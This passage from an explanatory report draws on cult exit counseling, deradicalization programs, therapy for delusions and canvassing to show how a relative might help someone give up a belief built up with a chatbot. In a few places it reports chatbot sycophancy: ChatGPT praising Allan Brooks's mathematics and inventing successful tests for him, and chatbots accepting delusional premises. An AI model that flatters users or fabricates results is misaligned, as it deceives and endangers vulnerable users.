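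None of these figures comes with a control group, and they come mostly from people who ran interventions or belonged to organizations critical of cults. It is hard to tell which way selection distorts Langone's result. Ten of his 62 cases ended in lawsuits, which he thought was far above the usual share, so parents with bad experiences may have been especially likely to reply. But families may have acted when a son or daughter was already wavering. Shupe reports that the sociologist David Bromley traced almost 400 attempted deprogrammings of Moonies and found that most of the successes involved new members or people who had already begun to leave.

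Many members leave without any help. Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential Unification Church workshops near London in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Richardson notes in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that more than 57,000 people joined the Children of God over 25 years, but the group had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that time.

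Deprogramming almost certainly caused many of the 39 departures to happen when they did. The deprogrammings in Langone's survey took 8.5 days on average. If half of all members leave within two years at a steady rate, fewer than 1 in 100 would happen to leave in any given 8.5 days. We don't know how many of those 39 people would have left within another year anyway.

Barker's rate also describes new recruits, and people who have stayed for years may be much less likely to leave. In Langone's survey, former members had spent an average of 28 months in their groups, while current members had already spent 82. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (Ungerleider and Wellisch, 1979) compared 50 current and former members, including people who had left after a deprogramming and people who had gone back. The groups differed significantly in how long they had been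 members and how strongly they had resisted. Comparisons of success rates would have to account for both.

No comparable figure exists for voluntary exit counseling on its own. Kent and Szimhart wrote in 2002 that scholars did not know what makes an intervention succeed. The case for preferring exit counseling to deprogramming rests on ethics, law and the experience of the people who switched.

### The dispute over brainwashing

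Most exit counselors attribute cult membership to "thought reform" or "mind control", ideas that draw on research into Chinese communist indoctrination in the 1950s. Many sociologists reject this explanation. Richardson argues that many recruits were looking for a new way of life, and that groups with a technique powerful enough to override people's will would not lose so many members. He also notes that one of the founding studies, by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, covered only 40 people and described just 11 in detail.

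High turnover rules out an irresistible technique, but not deception or pressure, which can work on some people even if they fail on most. Hassan says he asked his recruiters whether they belonged to a religious group, and they said no.

Richardson's other objection is more troubling for exit counselors. He argues that people learn the brainwashing account from their deprogrammers, so their later testimony that they were brainwashed is weak evidence for it. In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) reviews research that found deprogrammed former members condemned their groups considerably more than those who had left by themselves. The deprogrammed members may have had worse experiences to begin with, but some may also have replaced one doubtful belief with another by adopting their deprogrammers' view.

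Neither side was entirely detached. Counselors charged fees for their work, and Barker had publicly defended scholars who attended conferences sponsored by the Unification Church, though independent bodies funded her study. Tom can show Marta what the chatbot wrote and when she became surer without taking a side or telling her that it brainwashed her.

### What carries over to a chatbot user

Tom has a more complete record to work from than an exit counselor usually has, because Marta's chat history contains every message. A former Moonie has to reconstruct a workshop from memory, and Barker notes that such accounts become more selective over time. If Marta agrees to read the first week of messages with Tom, they can look for the evening when "an idea about the moon" became "my tidal formula", and ask what new evidence she had found in between.

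Hassan's practice of starting with other groups could also be adapted to beliefs formed with a chatbot. Marta could read about Allan Brooks before anyone mentions earthquakes. She would probably see that ChatGPT's praise was no evidence that his mathematics was right, and she might then recognize similar praise in her own chat. She could also change the numbers in her formula at random, present it to a fresh chatbot as a promising discovery, and see whether the reply is any less enthusiastic. No study has tested either idea on someone with such a belief.

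Hassan describes mind control as a two-way process, in which the target volunteers information and the recruiter uses it to steer them. Marta and her chatbot built the formula in a similar way. But Moonie recruiters classified people as thinkers, feelers, doers or believers and deliberately adjusted their pitch to suit. A chatbot adapts to its user without trying to recruit them into a church, so Tom can't expose a hypocritical leader as the former members exposed Moon. The closest equivalent is a false report by the chatbot itself, such as the successful tests that ChatGPT invented for Brooks.

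A cult member who spends a weekend with relatives is away from the group, but Marta could still consult her chatbot during such a visit. Hassan's many small contacts therefore seem more suitable than a single three-day meeting, since she can return to the chatbot once the meeting ends. She has fewer relationships to lose by changing her mind than someone who lives in a commune, but she may lose the one with the chatbot, which she talks to most.

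We can't tell from Barker's figures how many chatbot users would give up their beliefs without help. According to their parents, some cult members in Langone's survey left because they were tired of menial work and pressure from other members. Using a chatbot involves no menial work, and the chatbot is pleasant company, so its users may have fewer such reasons to stop.

Exit counselors can bring in former members of a group, but their equivalent is harder to find for a belief formed with a chatbot. People who have recovered from similar experiences, some of whom now meet in peer groups, can tell Marta how their own theories fell apart, but none of them has ever believed in her formula. The closest substitute for a former member's inside knowledge is what Marta wrote on the first evening, when the formula was still a remark about the moon, and the chat history has her exact words.

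## Deradicalization: debating beliefs and changing circumstances

Exit counselors usually count a case as a success when the member leaves the group. Governments that work with imprisoned terrorists also have to ask whether a prisoner who leaves the group has changed their mind, because someone who still believes in the cause might return to it. Some governments send clerics to argue with prisoners about religion, while other programs mostly offer mentors, training and jobs. Comparing the two should show what debate contributes, but very few researchers have tested this well.

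### Leaving without changing one's mind

Disengagement means leaving an extremist group or its violence, with or without a change of belief, while deradicalization means giving up the extremist beliefs. The psychologist John Horgan did much to establish this distinction. In *Deradicalization or Disengagement?*, Horgan (2008) describes interviews he began in 2006 with former members of more than a dozen extremist movements. Almost all of them had disengaged, though some later went back, and he considered none of them deradicalized.

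Behavior can change without a change in belief because people often leave a group for reasons that have little to do with whether its cause is right. Horgan lists pressure, anxiety, disillusionment with the group's tactics and a longing for something the person had before joining. Others go to prison or move into a political role. *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) quotes two former members of ETA, the Basque separatist group. One had not changed their view of armed struggle "in the least" but felt that three years was a fair contribution. The other was nearly 40 and about to get married.

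Kruglanski and colleagues distinguish disengagement from deradicalization differently. They don't count a fighter who switches from planting bombs to planning attacks as disengaged. They consider a person deradicalized if they now think violence is wrong or useless, and deradicalized to a lesser degree if they think only that it is no longer right for them personally. By this definition, the ETA member who felt they had done their share was partly deradicalized, although Horgan would probably say they had only disengaged. A program's success rate therefore depends on which definition its evaluators use.

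Researchers and practitioners also disagree about whether programs need to change beliefs. Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, argue that a person can be at low risk of reoffending without being deradicalized. Speckhard and Shajkovci (2018) accept that people can disengage without giving up their beliefs, but they want programs to keep addressing ideology because groups such as ISIS pose a partly ideological challenge. A practitioner interviewed in PBS's *Deradicalization Is Coming to America. Does It Work?* goes further and thinks people should renounce both the violence and its goals.

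### What the programs offer

Kruglanski and colleagues call a program explicit if it confronts the ideology and implicit if it addresses the person's needs and emotions instead. Most programs do some of both.

| Program | Who speaks to participants | What they argue | What else participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen's Committee for Dialogue | Islamic clerics | Islam does not justify the prisoners' violence | The prospect of release |
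| Saudi counseling program | Clerics, professors, psychologists and security officials | Extremists misunderstand jihad | Job training, art therapy, classes in history and psychology, help for families |
| Singapore's Religious Rehabilitation Group | Volunteer Muslim scholars | Extremists misread the Qur'an | Psychological counseling, and support for families from other organizations |
| EXIT programs in Sweden and Germany | Counselors, some of them former neo-Nazis | Little at first, though EXIT-Germany later expects people to examine their old ideology | Help with safety, housing and work |
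| Aarhus model in Denmark | Mentors, working with police and social services | People can pursue political or religious aims legally | Help with education, housing, work and health care |

The deradicalization committee Yemen set up in 2002 came closest to pure debate. Clerics met imprisoned jihadists and challenged the religious basis of their views. By 2008 the government had dropped the program amid accusations of bad faith, but other countries had already copied parts of it. Horgan thinks those countries paid too little attention to the program's limits.

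Clerics in these programs typically argue that the Qur'an forbids attacks on unarmed civilians and that jihad is mainly an inner struggle to be good. The programs choose scholars with what psychologists call epistemic authority, meaning that prisoners will take their word on religion. An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes a counterterrorism worker in Singapore who analyzed al-Qaeda's videos. She often found them convincing and had to go to the center's clerics to counter their effect. Unlike most prisoners, she already trusted the clerics and worked alongside them.

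In Indonesia, the police tried to earn that trust before anyone argued with the prisoners. According to the International Crisis Group's *"Deradicalisation" and Indonesian Prisons* (2007), officers got to know individual prisoners and helped their families with money. Many jihadists assumed that all government officials were enemies of Islam, so the officers hoped that kindness would lead prisoners to question that belief and then others. Scholars whom the movement respected then argued against some forms of jihad. Some prisoners came to accept that attacks on civilians, such as the 2002 Bali bombing, were wrong, and about two dozen members of the network Jemaah Islamiyah cooperated with the police. The Crisis Group judged that the economic aid mattered more than the religious arguments, although nobody had measured the two separately.

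Saudi Arabia's program also moved away from theology. *Reform School for Radicals* (The American Interest, 2011) reports that classes in subjects such as psychology, history and art therapy had come to greatly outnumber those on religion, and that job training was central.

Argument seems to have worked best in Egypt, where the extremists' own leaders made the case against violence. The Islamic Group gave up violence in 1997, and its leaders published at least 25 volumes urging followers to do the same. In 2007, a former commander of another group, al-Jihad, wrote a book against its violence and toured prisons to persuade members. Kruglanski and colleagues count both groups as successes. Prisoners could not easily accuse these leaders of ignorance, but they may also have followed them out of loyalty, as they had when the leaders favored violence.

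### The need to matter

Kruglanski and colleagues explain violent extremism by three factors, often called need, narrative and network. The need is for personal significance, which means mattering and having other people's respect. Humiliation, the threat of humiliation, or a chance at glory can make this need urgent. The narrative is an ideology that presents violence as a way to matter. The network is the people who share that narrative and honor those who act on it. As commitment to the cause grows, other goals such as family, work and safety matter less to the person. Deradicalization reverses this, either because the person stops seeing violence as a way to matter or because the other goals regain their importance.

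Some experiments support parts of this account. Students who wrote about a personal failure identified more strongly as Americans than students who wrote about a success. In another study, people who lost a rigged video game were more likely to choose to work in a group on the next task, which offered a chocolate bar as a prize. Feeling like a failure may therefore push people toward groups, though joining a group for a task like this is very different from joining an insurgency. Among detained members of the Tamil Tigers, the Sri Lankan separatist group, those who had recently felt more shame and insignificance were more supportive of violent struggle. The causation could run the other way, since defeat and detention would presumably humiliate the most committed fighters most.

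If the account is right, a cleric who refutes the narrative leaves the need unmet. The prisoner may then resist the argument to protect his sense of importance, or accept it and look for another cause. Christopher Boucek, who studied the Saudi program, similarly says in ASIS International's *Can Prisoners Be Deradicalized?* (2011) that such programs must give people something as well as take something away.

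### The Tamil Tigers study

The best-known test of this idea took place in Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers fought for an independent state from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then put about 12,000 people through what it called rehabilitation. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber et al., 2018) compared detainees who received the full program with others who received much less.

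According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, the full program offered classes from mathematics to motor mechanics, along with psychological counseling. Successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, mentored participants and talked about ways to succeed without violence. The first study included 490 people in the full program and 111 in the minimal one. Participants answered five questions about support for violent extremism and 11 about shame, humiliation and insignificance at the beginning and end of a year. Support for extremism fell in the full program, and by more than in the minimal one.

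In a second study, the researchers compared 179 former fighters who had been through rehabilitation with 144 Tamils from the same communities who had not taken part in the uprising. The former fighters were significantly less extreme.

These studies are better than most in the field because they have comparison groups, and the first also measured people's views beforehand. Both groups in the first study had lost the same war and spent the same year in detention, so neither defeat nor detention can easily explain why one group changed more. But the researchers do not seem to have randomly assigned people to the two programs. In an early analysis of a small part of the data, Kruglanski and colleagues describe a control group from one facility, matched to the others on many characteristics. Anything else unusual about that facility could have affected the result. The second study did not measure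 anyone's views before rehabilitation, so it can't show that the program caused the difference.

The more serious objection is that detainees may not have felt free to answer honestly. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program* notes that staff were present while the researchers collected data, and cites United Nations investigators who identified eight rehabilitation centers as sites of torture and other abuses. Publicly available sources link two of the researchers to the program, although their paper describes those who carried out the research as unaffiliated with the government. Ilankai Tamil Sangam is an advocacy organization, but Satkunanathan's *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka* (2018) also documents violations through interviews with former detainees, their families and their lawyers.

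Fear would have given both groups in the first study a reason to sound moderate, so fear alone does not explain the gap between them. But people in the full program may have learned more about which answers officials wanted. Fear is a bigger problem for the second study. Many of the former fighters had to report to the authorities after their release, and officials visited some at home unannounced, so they had more reason than their neighbors to hide any support for a separate state.

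Many detainees may never have been extremists. The Tigers had conscripted some, and others had spent only days or hours with the group. By the government's own count, only 1,351 detainees, about 11 percent, had been leaders or heavily involved in fighting.

The Sri Lankan program had no religious component, and the Tigers' cause was national rather than religious. If participants answered honestly, their extremist beliefs weakened without clerics or theological argument. The mentors did offer a kind of argument by describing other ways to succeed and being examples of them, but the study can't separate the mentors' effect from that of the classes or the counseling.

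Participants who kept in touch with other former fighters were significantly more extreme. This is consistent with networks sustaining belief, but more extreme people may also have been keener to keep in touch.

### Why success is hard to measure

Prisoners often have a strong incentive to say they have changed. Horgan notes that some programs release people after only an apparent shift in attitude. Suppose 50 of 100 prisoners have changed their minds, and all 50 say so. If release depends on the answer, 40 of the others might say so too, and only 56 percent of those who claim to have changed would be telling the truth. If only five of the others would lie in an anonymous survey, the figure would be 91 percent. Offering release can also create new grievances, as it did for prisoners described in IPAC's *An Indonesian Deradicalisation Program that Works* (2024), who were promised early release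 but had to wait long past the date for their paperwork.

Counting how many people return to terrorism avoids relying on their word, but most do not return anyway. Speckhard and Shajkovci observe that most freed members of older terrorist groups stayed away without any program. *Deradicalization Programs* (2024) cites an estimate that about 20 percent of former terrorism prisoners in Indonesia become involved again. If that were the rate without help, a program that had no effect could report 80 percent success. Researchers would need about 200 people in a program and 200 outside it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that it halved the rate. Indonesia did not have that many in 2007, when it held about 170 men for jihadist crimes and had released about 150 others.

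Boucek found that Saudi officials had judged about 700 of 2,000 participants rehabilitated and released them, but the officials' judgment doesn't show whether the prisoners' beliefs had changed.

Programs may also attract people who are already changing. The Crisis Group complained that nobody had checked whether the Indonesian prisoners who cooperated had disapproved of bombings from the start. Events outside prison also matter. Programs work best when the terrorists have lost political momentum, according to *Terrorist de-radicalization shows promise, comprehensive study finds* (2010), a summary of research on 15 countries. XCEPT (2022), a review of prison programs, warns that Sri Lanka's apparent success followed the Tigers' total military defeat and might not carry over elsewhere.

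### What the reviews found

The available evidence favors practical support over debate. The *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, from a Canadian network of practitioners, covers programs for people who are already extremists. Its researchers searched 11,836 studies published up to 2019 and found only 17 evaluated robustly enough to include. Efforts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and less effective on average than efforts to help people leave extremism and rejoin society. Evaluators described education, job training and social activities as successful more often than religious education or online challenges to extremist ideas. A less detailed check of studies from 2020 to 2024 led to largely the same conclusions.

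The researchers warn that the underlying studies have substantial weaknesses. They also compared the studies in words rather than calculating an average effect, so we don't know how large the difference is. The comparison may make debate look less effective than it is, because changing people's beliefs is harder than finding them work.

Other reviews give less support for ranking programs. CREST's *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* found that most programs reported some benefit, but there was too little data to say which worked best. It also found no clear evaluation of former extremists as mentors, although many programs use them. A planned meta-analysis comparing different strategies may give a better answer, but Valdebenito and Eisner (2025), who describe it in *Protocol*, have not yet reported results. Current advice tends to be general.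 For example, CNA's *Pathways to Change* (2026) draws on a 2025 study of a community program to recommend support that suits each person's needs and culture.

### Has anyone tested the argument alone?

None of these evaluations compares the same program with and without ideological debate. *Insights from a deradicalization program in Indonesian prisons* comes fairly close. It examines whether training in two psychological skills, expressing emotions and thinking flexibly, made detainees more receptive to religious discussions. Neither skill predicted whether detainees accepted democratic life. Among detainees who scored high on flexible thinking, those who also expressed their emotions well were more willing to accept the state's authority over a caliphate. The result suggests a person's state of mind affects how they respond to debate. But the detainees took part in religious discussions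 anyway, so the study doesn't show whether the discussions helped.

Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of an argument, but they rarely involve committed extremists. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of messages meant to counter extremist narratives. Twelve were randomized trials, but the participants were mainly high school and university students. The clearest sign of harm still comes from the experiment in which messages against ISIS raised support for the group among people with a strong need for firm answers. But those people read one short text online, whereas a prisoner may talk to the same cleric for months.

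There is no good evidence that debating prisoners entrenches their beliefs, partly because hardly anyone has looked. The Crisis Group noted that little had been done to find out whether Indonesia's program had caused a backlash among jihadists. The Institute for Futures Studies (2022) makes a related complaint about government programs to prevent radicalization. Without evaluations, critics who say these programs do harm can't be proved right or wrong.

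### What Marta would lose

Marta's formula gives her a reason to be proud, work to do each evening and the company of a chatbot that will always discuss it. If Tom disproves the formula at lunch, she could lose all three at once, and he will have offered nothing in their place. On the significance account, she might therefore defend the formula, or give it up and start a new project on volcanoes with the same chatbot the following week.

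Tom could look for other ways to meet the same needs. A retired surveyor might enjoy helping a local geology society map old landslides with people who would value her skills and talk to her about them. She could do this while remaining 90 percent sure of the formula. The work would not show that the formula is wrong, but it might make the formula easier to give up when she sees evidence against it.

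A replacement isn't always necessary. In the debunking dialogues, many people became less sure of a conspiracy theory after an AI gave them only facts. Most of them probably had less to lose than Marta. The effects were smaller among people who considered their theory very important, which fits the idea that a belief is harder to give up when it meets a need. But those people may also have had more reasons for believing it.

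Horgan's distinction gives Tom another option. If Marta plans to spend her savings on advertisements warning of the next earthquake, he can ask her to wait without first getting her to admit she is wrong. Brooks could likewise have stopped writing to security agencies while still believing in chronoarithmics. But if Marta keeps discussing the formula with her chatbot every night, she has only partly disengaged, because each conversation can give her new reasons to believe it.

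## Asking questions instead of rebutting: evidence from therapy and canvassing

In the 1970s, psychiatric researchers compared two ways of arguing with patients who had long-standing delusions. Deradicalization programs have hardly tried this kind of comparison. There were very few patients, but the work directly tested the warning that challenging a false belief head-on makes it worse.

### Confronting a delusion or working around it

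Watts, Powell and Austin (1973), in *The Modification of Abnormal Beliefs*, feared that a therapist who attacked a delusion would provoke reactance and reinforce it. They proposed four rules:

1. Start with the beliefs the patient holds least strongly.
2. Ask the patient to consider another explanation, not to accept it.
3. Challenge the evidence for the belief, not the belief itself.
4. Encourage the patient to voice the arguments against it.

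After a pilot with one patient, they tested the rules on two men with schizophrenia who avoided company because each thought he looked feminine. Each man had muscle relaxation first, then six sessions of discussion under the four rules, then gradual practice in situations he had been avoiding. The men rated their beliefs from 0 to 4 after each stage. One man's average was 2.4 at the start, 2.6 after relaxation and 1.9 after the discussions. The other's was 1.4, 1.6 and 0.9. Neither average changed much during the practice stage. The timing suggests that the discussions helped, though a delayed benefit from the relaxation would look the same. Nobody confronted either man, so the study can't show that a blunter approach would have done worse.

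Milton, Patwa and Hafner (1978) made that comparison in *Confrontation vs. Belief Modification in Persistently Deluded Patients*. They randomly assigned 16 patients, who had all had delusions for at least five years, to five weekly sessions in one of two styles. Each patient rated ten delusional ideas from 0 to 8, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Seven patients in each group completed all the measures.

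| | Confrontation | Gradual modification |
|---|---|---|
| Where the therapist started | The beliefs the patient held most strongly | The beliefs the patient held least strongly |
| What the therapist did | Denied the beliefs politely but firmly, and argued that patients must be mistaken or they would not be in hospital | Avoided disagreeing where possible, and discussed other explanations |
| Average conviction after five sessions | Slightly lower, not significant | Slightly lower, not significant |
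| Average conviction six weeks later | Fell less than in the other group | Significantly lower |
| Patients surer after the sessions than before | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Confrontation may have backfired for the four patients in the bottom row. But the confrontation group as a whole did not become surer, and the groups were tiny. If the style of the sessions made no difference and four of the 14 patients became surer by chance, all four would be in the same group about 7 percent of the time. There was also no untreated group. Averaging ten ratings removes some of the random error, but conviction in a delusion can swing widely from week to week. Garety (1985) had two patients rate their delusions over ten weeks, and both patients' ratings varied considerably.

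The confrontation also had features that Tom could avoid. It began with the patient's most cherished belief, and it used the patient's hospital stay as proof that they were wrong, which is closer to an insult than to evidence. Milton's team did not test any challenge like Tom's list of missed earthquakes.

Some psychiatrists have defended confrontation. *Delusions*, a 1982 paper, argued that patients hold delusions less rigidly than people had assumed, and that confronting them with reality may help in some cases. It listed four factors that might predict when confrontation helps: how understandable the delusion is in the context of the patient's life, how firmly the patient holds it, how far it has developed, and the diagnosis. Confrontation would presumably be more likely to help someone who has held a theory for three weeks and keeps asking for reality checks than someone who has held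 a delusion for five years.

Psychiatrists do challenge delusions. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (2014) analyzed recordings of 14 such meetings and found three common approaches, each used in at least 12 of them. One was to question the patient's beliefs or offer other explanations. According to *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, a 2020 review, this often made patients defensive. The recordings don't show what the patients believed a week later, and a defensive reply could precede any of the outcomes Tom might find after his lunch with Marta.

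### How a therapist examines a belief

Cognitive therapy for psychosis takes the gradual approach further. Over a course of structured sessions, often alongside medication, a therapist and a patient investigate the patient's belief together. Turkington and Siddle (1998), in *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions*, compare the pair to two research workers who test one hypothesis after another to see which fits best. The therapist tries neither to confront the patient nor to pretend to agree. If the patient seems to want an argument, the therapist might say that the patient's explanation is possible and ask whether there could be another.

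In the early sessions, the therapist finds out when the belief began, how sure the patient is of it, how it makes them feel and what it leads them to do, without contradicting anything. The therapist then asks what Turkington and Siddle call peripheral questions, which ask how something would work in practice and don't challenge the core of the belief.

Suppose Marta, who has no diagnosis, talked to a therapist who worked this way. The therapist asks what first made her think of the moon, and Marta says that two big earthquakes both happened within three days of a full moon. The therapist asks how many days in a month are that close to one, and Marta counts seven. The therapist then asks how often an earthquake would land on one of those days if the moon had nothing to do with it, and Marta works out that it would be about one time in four. The therapist also asks about the other earthquakes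 she remembers from those years, which Marta has never looked up. The therapist doesn't tell her what to conclude, but asks her to divide 100 points between the explanations they have so far. Marta, who would have given coincidence no points an hour earlier, gives it 15 and gives the formula 85.

Marta can't attribute this doubt to jealousy, because she did the arithmetic herself. If the research on self-persuasion applies, a doubt she worked out may also last longer than one she heard from someone else, although nobody seems to have tested that on a belief like hers.

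Some questions are less gentle. If a patient says she is the Queen of Spain, a therapist can suppose this is true and ask when her coronation was, or whether she could teach the therapist some Spanish. Turkington and Siddle keep this kind of questioning for patients who have already begun to doubt, because it is far more challenging. If Tom asked Marta why no seismologist had ever heard of her formula, she would recognize the question as a rebuttal.

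Turkington and Siddle describe a former accountant, David, who had believed for more than 20 years that the Mafia was watching him. He thought cars that made U-turns or flashed their lights were signals about his movements. With a nurse's help, he watched for these cars and was puzzled to find that they were infrequent and mostly easy to explain. After several such exercises his confidence began to fall, and he agreed for the first time to take an antipsychotic drug. Six years later he showed no sign of the delusion. Turkington and Siddle say they don't know whether the therapy or the drug was responsible.

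As David's delusion faded, he became depressed, and the nurses described him as "like a man in a vacuum". The therapist had also explored what the belief meant to him, and his answers suggested a need to be special, which fits the idea that people hold on to extreme beliefs in order to matter. His depression lifted after the therapist brought in relatives and family photographs, and he came to see his place in the family differently. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his theory collapsed. Anyone who talks a relative out of such a belief should plan to stay close for a while afterward.

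A therapist may not need to create the first doubt. Psychiatric Times describes a study suggesting that most patients with delusions have at least one reason to doubt them before any treatment meant to encourage doubt. Brett-Jones, Garety and Hemsley (1987) interviewed nine patients every week for up to six months and avoided discussing the delusions except to take measurements. Each patient at some point mentioned an event that had weakened or ended a belief. The patients who eventually gave up their delusions had also responded more reasonably when asked how an imagined event that contradicted their belief would affect them. So Tom could begin by asking Marta what bothers her about the formula.

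### How much conviction falls in therapy

The first studies of cognitive therapy for delusions had few patients. In *Measurement and modification of delusional beliefs* (1990), two of six people gave up their beliefs completely and three others became significantly less sure.

Larger trials have found smaller benefits. *What Constitutes Sufficient Evidence for Case Formulation–Driven CBT for Psychosis?* (Turner, Burger and colleagues, 2020) combined 35 randomized trials and found that delusions improved by 0.37 standard deviations more with cognitive therapy than in the comparison groups. A difference of that size means that about 64 percent of people in the comparison groups have worse delusions than the average person who got the therapy. An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Psychosis Show a Sustainable Effect on Delusions?* (Mehl, Werner and Lincoln, 2015), found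 a benefit over usual treatment of 0.27 standard deviations, and of 0.25 almost a year later.

Neither analysis found that cognitive therapy was significantly better for delusions than other active treatments, although Turner's team had too few trials to be sure. Some of the benefit may therefore come from regular meetings with a kind and attentive person. The trials also tend to rate delusions on scales that combine conviction with distress and time spent thinking about the belief, so a patient's score can improve even if they are just as sure of the belief as before.

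A trial by Freeman and colleagues (2021) deals with both problems. They offered 130 people with persistent persecutory delusions either a newer form of cognitive therapy called Feeling Safe or befriending, in which a therapist chatted with them about neutral subjects. Conviction fell about 11 points more with the therapy on a 100-point scale, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20. Friendly company therefore doesn't fully explain the therapy's effect, and neither does argument, since much of the therapy consists of improving sleep, reducing worry and going into feared situations to learn that they are safe.

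Average results hide large differences between patients. *Theory driven psychological therapy for persecutory delusions* (2024) tracked patients' conviction from session to session. One group started at 95 percent and was still above 90 after 19 sessions. A second group started almost as high, at 88 percent, and ended at about 15. The second group was still at 80 percent after nine sessions, so the two groups did not look very different halfway through. If Tom gives up after three conversations because Marta is still convinced, he won't know whether her conviction would have fallen later.

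A patient who believes that people are plotting to kill him would be relieved to learn that he is wrong, but Marta would lose something she is proud of. That difference probably matters a great deal. The delusional beliefs in reports sent to the Human Line Project were most often grandiose, like hers, so the results for persecutory delusions may be too optimistic a guide to beliefs formed with a chatbot.

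### Changing what a person does

Conviction and behavior can change separately. Hole, Rush and Beck (1979), in *A Cognitive Investigation of Schizophrenic Delusions*, interviewed eight patients repeatedly. One man was spending 16 hours a day gathering evidence for lawsuits against the government, which he blamed for his breakdown. Two weeks after the study ended, he was still 100 percent sure the government was to blame, but he had decided not to pursue several of the suits because he considered them a waste of time. Two techniques aim mainly at changing what people do, even if they remain convinced.

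Motivational interviewing began as a way to counsel problem drinkers. The counselor asks open questions, reflects the answers back, and listens for the person's own reasons to change, such as wanting to sleep better or to stop quarreling with a spouse. The counselor does not argue for change, because that tends to lead the other person to argue against it.

The evidence for motivational interviewing in psychosis is thin. Barkhof and colleagues (2013) compared it with health education in 114 patients with schizophrenia who had relapsed after neglecting their medication. Overall, it did not improve how reliably they took their medication or reduce hospital admissions. *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis* (2021) taught the method to 31 caregivers in four hour-long sessions. Nearly all completed at least three, and 84 percent said they would definitely recommend the training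 to a friend. The pilot measured only whether the training was practical and whether caregivers liked it, so it doesn't show whether patients accepted treatment or became less sure of their beliefs.

The psychologist Xavier Amador developed LEAP, which stands for listen, empathize, agree and partner. He spent seven years trying to convince his brother, who had schizophrenia, that he was ill. In Psychwire's *How to Help Someone Come to Terms with their Illness*, Amador says that this gained nothing and damaged their relationship. LEAP draws partly on motivational interviewing. A relative first listens for the person's goals and feelings, then sympathizes with the feelings. The two look for something they agree on, such as the person's need for sleep, and the relative suggests treatment as a way to meet that need.

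The person will probably ask at some point whether the relative believes them. Amador (2026), in *When Patients Don’t Know They Are Ill*, recommends asking permission to postpone the answer. If the person insists, the relative should apologize, acknowledge that they could be wrong, and agree to disagree. Tom might tell Marta that he is sorry, that he doesn't see the formula the way she does, that he could be mistaken, and that he hopes they won't fight about it.

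Clinicians often worry that sympathy will feed a delusion. Amador argues that it doesn't, because telling someone you would be scared too confirms their fear without confirming the plot they believe in. This distinction is reasonable, and it fits the simulations in which chatbots did more harm by accepting a delusional premise than by sympathizing with distress, but Amador cites no trial to support it. A randomized trial of LEAP that he and two colleagues reported briefly in 2009 was designed to improve motivation, insight into schizophrenia and adherence to medication, not to lower conviction in a particular delusion.

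LEAP doesn't try to change beliefs. Amador counts it as a success when a patient says, "Okay, I will take the medicine even though I don't need it". This makes sense for the people he designed it for. About half of people with schizophrenia have anosognosia, an inability to recognize their illness that Amador attributes to the brain and that typically lasts for years. Brooks, by contrast, gave up his theory on the day a second chatbot told him plainly that it was almost certainly false. If his family had followed LEAP to the letter, they might have kept his trust but would not have given him the plain answer he turned out to need.

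### Stories at the front door

Political campaigners face a similar problem with people who have no delusions. In deep canvassing, a canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks for their opinion and listens without judging it. The two then exchange personal stories. In a conversation about unauthorized immigrants, the canvasser might talk about an immigrant they know and ask the voter about a time when someone showed them compassion.

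*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven US locations. The first experiment compared full conversations with otherwise identical ones that left out the exchange of stories and so relied on argument. Argument alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or on views about immigration policy. Conversations that included the stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, about transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

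These effects are very small. With an effect of 0.08, a randomly chosen voter who had the full conversation would have a more favorable attitude than a randomly chosen voter who did not about 52 percent of the time. Effects this small also make it hard to tell whether an argument does nothing or has half the effect of a story.

Later work suggests that it is the persuader's stories, rather than the listening, that change minds. In *Listen for a Change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,485 people, separately varying whether the persuader told a story about an immigrant and how well the persuader listened. The story changed attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the persuader but did not make the persuader more convincing.

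### When facts work and when stories do

The canvassing results and *Just the Facts* can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. In *Just the Facts*, evidence produced most of the effect, and an AI that relied on sympathy and stories achieved little. One reason for the difference may be that the experiments tried to change different things. Whether voters think unauthorized immigrants deserve legal help depends largely on their feelings about those immigrants and their sense of fairness, so they can accept every statistic a canvasser recites and still say no. Whether the government planned 9/11 is a question of fact, and a story about a grieving firefighter has almost no bearing on it.

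The listeners differed too. People in the debunking experiments had agreed to a paid task and gave the reasons that the AI responded to. A voter who opens the door to a canvasser hasn't asked to discuss immigration, and the canvasser can't recite two dozen relevant facts from memory. A story may be more persuasive there because it gives the voter a reason to keep listening. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving both treatments to willing and unwilling listeners on the same subject.

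Marta's formula is a factual belief, so evidence should matter more than stories in the end. But Tom needs her to listen to the evidence, and she isn't always willing. Santoro's result suggests that listening to her probably won't make her any less sure of the formula, but it may improve her opinion of Tom. That matters a lot if she would otherwise stop answering his calls. The danger is that if he listens kindly for six months and never mentions the missed earthquakes, they may get along very well but she may still be 90 percent sure of the formula.

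An attitude may also underlie the belief. If Marta thinks seismologists look down on people like her, more earthquake data won't change that, but meeting a friendly seismologist might.

### What clinicians tell relatives

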